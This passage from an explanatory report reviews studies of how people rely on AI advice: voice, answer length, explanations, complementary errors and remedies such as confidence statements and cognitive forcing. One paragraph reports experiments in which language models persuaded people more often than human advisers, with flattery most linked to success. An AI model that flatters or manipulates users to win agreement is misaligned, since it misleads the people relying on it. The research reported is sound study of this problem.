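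A few visible mistakes can also lead people to ignore good advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to judge whether reviews of books and beer were positive and to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the book reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time, but most people could spot most of its errors. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people judging book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering the law school questions. One worker stopped taking the AI's advice after it gave two wrong answers. This fits the finding that a wrong answer changes people's expectations of a model more often than a right one does.

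### Voice, conversation and length

A human-like manner can make information seem more reliable. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model. People who also heard a voice speak the answers rated the information as more accurate than those who only read them. The experiment did not measure whether people acted on the answers.

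Jones and colleagues measured whether students changed their answers after some had a conversation with a language model and others saw only a one-line hint giving the answer it recommended. Across all conditions, students changed correct answers 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. Part of this difference must come from the model's arguments, since the hint contained none. Advisers can also persuade people without seeming human. In another of the team's experiments, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

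Human-like wording can reduce reliance too. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who used an AI search tool to answer medical questions. When the tool's answers included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but…" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

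Longer answers also raise confidence without making errors easier to spot. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely answers from three models were to be correct. They varied the answers' length and how certain their wording was. The longest answers typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in the longer answers. But in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they had rated the right one higher only 54% of the time with long answers and 57% with the shortest, where guessing would give 50%.

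The experiment shows that readers can miss uncertainty that is measurable inside the model. Each model assigns a probability to its answer, which users do not normally see. When answers were ranked by this probability, a right answer came above a wrong one 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the figures may differ for current ones.

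Access to AI can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer and most of the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost never declined, and they were more confident. When no reward was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but gave fewer correct answers, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

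### Explanations that persuade

Designers often add explanations, hoping users will notice when the AI's reasoning is bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 people. They chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the people, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's judgement of a review.

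For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they did better than either alone, reaching 89% when the AI stated its confidence and 88% when it also explained its recommendation, so the explanations added nothing. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was book reviews, where explanations slightly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its errors were so easy to see.

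Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect when they let people see separate assessments of each car. People followed the advice more often when the photographs and the specifications pointed to the same conclusion, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether the two sources agreed or not. When the sources disagreed, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

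Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference to how well human-AI pairs performed. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An explanation that only made people accept more advice would produce such gains whenever the AI was usually right. Even an unfaithful explanation could do this if it sounded convincing.

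### Partners who make different mistakes

Differences between people and AI make errors harder to anticipate, but they can also make a second opinion more useful. Suppose a person and a system each get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. How much they gain by working together depends on how many questions they both get wrong. The last two columns below show the results if they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, and if they can identify the right answer in three out of four disagreements.

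| Errors in common | Both right | Disagree | Correct with a coin toss | Correct if they settle 75% of disagreements rightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 15 | 75 | 10 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 80 | 88 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 90 |

If the two made unrelated mistakes, they would share four errors on average by chance. A partner adds nothing if it makes exactly the same errors, however accurate it is, or if it makes different errors but nobody can tell who is right when the two disagree. Confidence can help show who is right, provided that each partner tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

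Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested this with 4,800 distorted photographs of objects such as bears, boats and ovens. In total, 145 people made about 29,000 classifications, rating their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks classified the same images. A statistical program then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or a person and a network, giving more weight to confident answers.

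The program also estimated how closely the partners' judgements were related. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network. For two equally skilled partners, the strength of the pair is:

r = (a/σ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Here, a is how far a partner's score for the correct label typically exceeds its scores for the wrong ones, σ is how much those scores vary, and ρ is the correlation between the partners. A higher r means greater accuracy. If ρ is 1, the second partner only repeats the first, so r is the same as for one partner alone. Adding the second partner increases r by about 8% when ρ is 0.7 and by about 20% when ρ is 0.4.

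A much less accurate partner adds less, even if its errors are different. Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons and found that a person paired with a network beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks only when the person and the network were similarly accurate. Within that range, a network that was less accurate than a person could still help her more than another person would, and a person who was less accurate than a network could still improve its results more than another network would.

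Much of the benefit came from confidence. On the least distorted images, the person-network pairs were right 93.3% of the time when the program used both partners' confidence and corrected for their usual mistakes, and 89.5% of the time without any of this information. On the most distorted images, they were right 74.8% of the time with it and 63.6% without it. The program always combined the answers, so nobody had to decide whether to accept the network's. That may be why the results look better than those of most experiments in which a person makes the final choice.

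Steyvers and colleagues point out that a good adviser should be as independent of the user's judgement as possible, whereas a good model of human vision should make the same errors as people. Making a network's errors more like ours may make them easier to anticipate, but may also leave fewer that a human partner can correct. People seem to place some value on an adviser that differs from them. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes evidence that people use AI advice more when it complements their own expertise, although they do not always trust it more.

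### Remedies

A remedy should make people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject right ones. Warnings often fail this test. In the example of 100 cases, suppose a warning cuts the acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 30%. If it also cuts the acceptance of right outputs from 90% to 72.5%, joint accuracy stays at 83.2% and the user has more work to do.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists attempts to reduce overreliance with disclaimers, highlighting, expressions of doubt and sources. In one of the broader tests, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people a language model's advice on logic and estimation problems. They added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain parts of the text, or left people to work out the answer from the model's reasoning. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did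 not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model.

A model's stated confidence tells people how likely a particular answer is to be right, which a general warning does not. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of stating confidence from their 2024 data by keeping only the ratings where the model's wording happened to match its internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those cases, people's confidence in the answers was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, even when they had reason to doubt it.

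The outcome was better for the beer reviews because participants could judge doubtful cases themselves. Some described a simple rule, such as accepting the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. An AI's stated confidence is therefore most useful to someone who can check the answer or pass the case to someone else.

Another remedy is to make people think before they accept advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's in one version, wait for the advice in another, and ask for it in the third. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking, and Jones and colleagues found that such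 people were the best at resisting a model's arguments.

Deciding first takes time, which often defeats the purpose of using AI. If the property manager worked out every date before looking at the model's answer, she would lose the 10 minutes that each correct date saves her. The method makes more sense when a mistake would do far more harm than the delay, as in reading a scan.

In the experiments where people could decline to answer, those paid for accuracy asked for AI advice less often, said "I don't know" somewhat more often and gave more correct answers. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without access to AI.

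Feedback had a larger effect in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, cutting the success of a consistently wrong model from 48% to 21%. Outside a laboratory, people often ask about things they cannot check, or find out only much later whether the advice was good. The property manager can create her own feedback by working out a random sample of dates herself each month and comparing them with the model's. She should also record the kind of lease behind each error, because with only an overall score she would have the same problem as the students who trusted a model after four right answers.

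Korteling and colleagues recommend courses on how AI differs from human minds. Such training might discourage users from assuming that a task is as hard for a machine as it is for them. Their framework for these courses is a proposal, not evidence that the training works. A trial would need to measure how often trainees rely on AI too much and how often too little, both before and after the course. It should preferably use a system that is new to them, since lessons about one model's weaknesses may not apply to another.

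People can also avoid much of the case-by-case judgement by dividing the work in advance. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis tried this. They showed a small average gain over the better partner (g = 0.22), which could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work had better results than the others, relative to both people alone and the better partner, though they may have differed in other ways too. The property manager divides the work when she gives the model only the leases that are easy according to its ability profile. She no longer has to judge each date by how convincing the answer sounds, but she depends on the profile being right about which leases are easy.
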